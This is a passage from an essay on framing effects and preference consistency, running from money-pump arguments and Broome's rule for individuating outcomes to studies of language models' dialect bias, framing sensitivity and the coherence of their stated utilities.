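Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* that the models they tested also associated dialect speakers with negative traits, but labelling people as dialect speakers increased the bias more than using the dialect did. Hidden bias is therefore not always stronger than open bias, and which is stronger may depend on which groups developers have trained a model to discuss carefully.

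Training a model to predict accurately does not teach it to separate relevant information from information that should not count, because both improve predictions. Dialect helps a model predict the next word, and it may help predict what prejudiced writers say about a speaker. A model also needs to recognise dialect to understand the text. The requirement that a verdict about the speaker should not depend on dialect comes from law and ethics rather than from the data.

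### A trading cycle

Preferences that change with the description can be expensive. Suppose an official responds to the disease problem as most of Tversky and Kahneman's students did, and would pay $1 million for the preferred programme. The sure programme is already in place, and a consultant charges for each change.

1. The consultant describes both programmes in terms of deaths. The official prefers the gamble and pays $1 million to switch to it.
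2. Before the gamble is carried out, the consultant describes both programmes in terms of lives saved. The official prefers the sure programme and pays another $1 million to switch back.
3. The consultant describes the sure programme in terms of deaths again, which costs nothing.

The official now has the original programme and $2 million less, and the consultant can start again. In Bermúdez's notation, the official exchanges $F_2(o)$ for $A$, then $A$ for $F_1(o)$. The consultant then turns $F_1(o)$ back into $F_2(o)$ by changing the words.

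Incomplete preferences do not automatically prevent such losses. Someone with no preference between $o$ and $A$ has no reason to pay for a swap, but may accept a free one. They may also have no preference between $A$ and $o$ minus a dollar, since a small change in price need not create a preference. Two permissible swaps then leave them with $o$ minus a dollar, which is worse than $o$. To avoid this, they have to take their earlier choices into account. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that people do something similar when they stick to an arbitrary first choice in later, related decisions.

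Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated a loss of this general kind, although without repeated trades. They gave 150 people two decisions together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so this combination is $10 better whatever happens. When another 86 people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one.

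### How finely to divide outcomes

The official could reply that a programme people describe in terms of deaths is a different outcome from one they describe in terms of lives saved. If so, the payments bought something the official wanted, and the official never reversed a preference.

The philosopher John Broome discussed this kind of reply in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing mountains, because climbing frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers climbing to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. These preferences form a cycle, which Maurice can break by treating staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down the mountains as different outcomes.

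If anyone may divide outcomes like this without limit, consistency rules out nothing. Let $M$ be the set of available options, including how they are described, and let $c(M)$ be the option that an agent chooses. Treat each option as part of a combined outcome $(x, M)$ and define

$$u(x, M) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x = c(M), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Every choice the agent makes now maximises $u$, however erratic the choices look. The official who pays twice and the student whose choice reverses with the wording both count as perfectly consistent. So would Bermúdez's agents if the description is part of what they choose, because $F_1(o)$ and $F_2(o)$ are then different objects of preference, and valuing them differently doesn't violate description invariance.

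So before we can require consistency, we need a rule for which outcomes count as the same. Broome's rule is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If avoiding cowardice is a good reason to prefer an outcome, Maurice may draw his distinction. Changing "200 saved" to "400 die" gives the official no reason to prefer one outcome to the other, unless the wording also carries information.

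Under the rule, we can't test whether people are rational without judging what they value. We have to decide which differences could justify a preference, and we can't do that by checking for consistency alone. We face the same problem when we choose $\phi$, the map from inputs to states, before asking whether a network merges equivalent inputs.

### Exploitation, reflection and training

An agent that loses money to the consultant has a reason to change, but it need not conclude that the two descriptions refer to one outcome. It could refuse to pay for the same programme twice, or stop dealing with the consultant. Exploitation also affects only distinctions that somebody can profit from, and only agents that have something to lose. The $2 million counts as a loss only if the official begins and ends with the same outcome. If the official cares about the description, the money bought something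 the official values, so the argument from exploitation already relies on a rule like Broome's.

Reflection might lead an agent to adopt the rule for its own reasons. Kahneman and Tversky thought people who see both versions of the disease problem want to answer them consistently, but the data are mixed. McKenzie and colleagues report that in Frisch's 1993 study, 69% of the people who had shown the effect in one experiment, and 47% in another, agreed that the two versions should be treated alike.

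McKenzie and colleagues asked people to rate ground beef described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat", and 45% gave the two descriptions different ratings. When the researchers showed the descriptions side by side and explained that they differed only in wording, 15% of participants changed their ratings. After reading arguments on both sides, another 2% did. Many participants may have had good reason not to change their ratings, since the wording can hint at how the beef compares with other beef.

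Reflection was much more effective in Tversky and Kahneman's money problem, where adding up the gambles made the loss obvious. Reflection also requires an agent to consider both descriptions at once. A language model that answers them in separate conversations cannot do this unless someone puts them in the same prompt or stores its earlier answers.

Explicit training can cover more cases, because a developer can pair descriptions that no user would present together. But as with the consistency training described earlier, the developer has to decide which descriptions should lead to the same answer. The trained model can apply the developer's rule consistently without being able to judge whether the rule fits a new case.

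### Coherence in language models' preferences

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' stated preferences fit together. They showed models pairs of short texts describing outcomes, asked which outcome they preferred, and put each question in both orders. They then fitted a utility with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ to each outcome, so that the probability of preferring $x$ to $y$ is

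$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x) - \mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \sigma^2(y)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This formula fitted the choices of more capable models better, and cyclical preferences became rarer in these models.

This kind of coherence does not show that a model treats equivalent descriptions alike. Suppose it prefers "200 of 600 people are saved" to the gamble, and the gamble to "400 of 600 people die". This ranking of three texts has no cycle, so a set of utilities can fit it perfectly. The reversal appears only when the researcher counts the first and last texts as the same outcome. Mazeika and colleagues reported similar utilities when they reworded the question, relabelled the options or changed the language. Those checks, unlike a high coherence score, are evidence of stability under those particular changes.

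Averaging over both orders also makes a model that always picks the first option look indifferent, because it chooses each outcome half the time. Mazeika and colleagues interpret such answers as expressing indifference, but they could also mean that the model has no preference at all. Improving one option slightly, for example by adding a small sum of money, could distinguish the two cases. An indifferent model should then choose the improved option in either order, while a model with no preference might keep picking the first.

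Other studies found that answers depend heavily on presentation. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' answers to survey questions meant to measure their cultural values were highly unstable across formats. This shows that a forced choice in one format can be a poor guide to a general preference. It does not refute the trend with scale, since the questions and methods differ.

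In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) report a clear framing effect. They asked models about moral dilemmas in versions that swapped what "yes" and "no" meant, for example by asking whether to do something or whether to refrain from it. Most of the models tended to answer "no" either way, so their advice reversed with the wording. The human participants did not show this bias. These reversals are harder to defend than a different response to "half empty", because the change in wording gave the models little reason to change their advice.

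In 2026, Huang and colleagues found sensitivity to a user's distress. This case is more ambiguous, because distress is relevant to how a model should phrase its reply but usually not to whether the user is right.

Cheung and colleagues studied models from 2024, so the effect may differ in size in current ones. They compared models before and after fine-tuning, and the results suggest that the bias towards "no" came largely from fine-tuning them as chatbots. Training can therefore introduce a dependence on wording as well as remove one.
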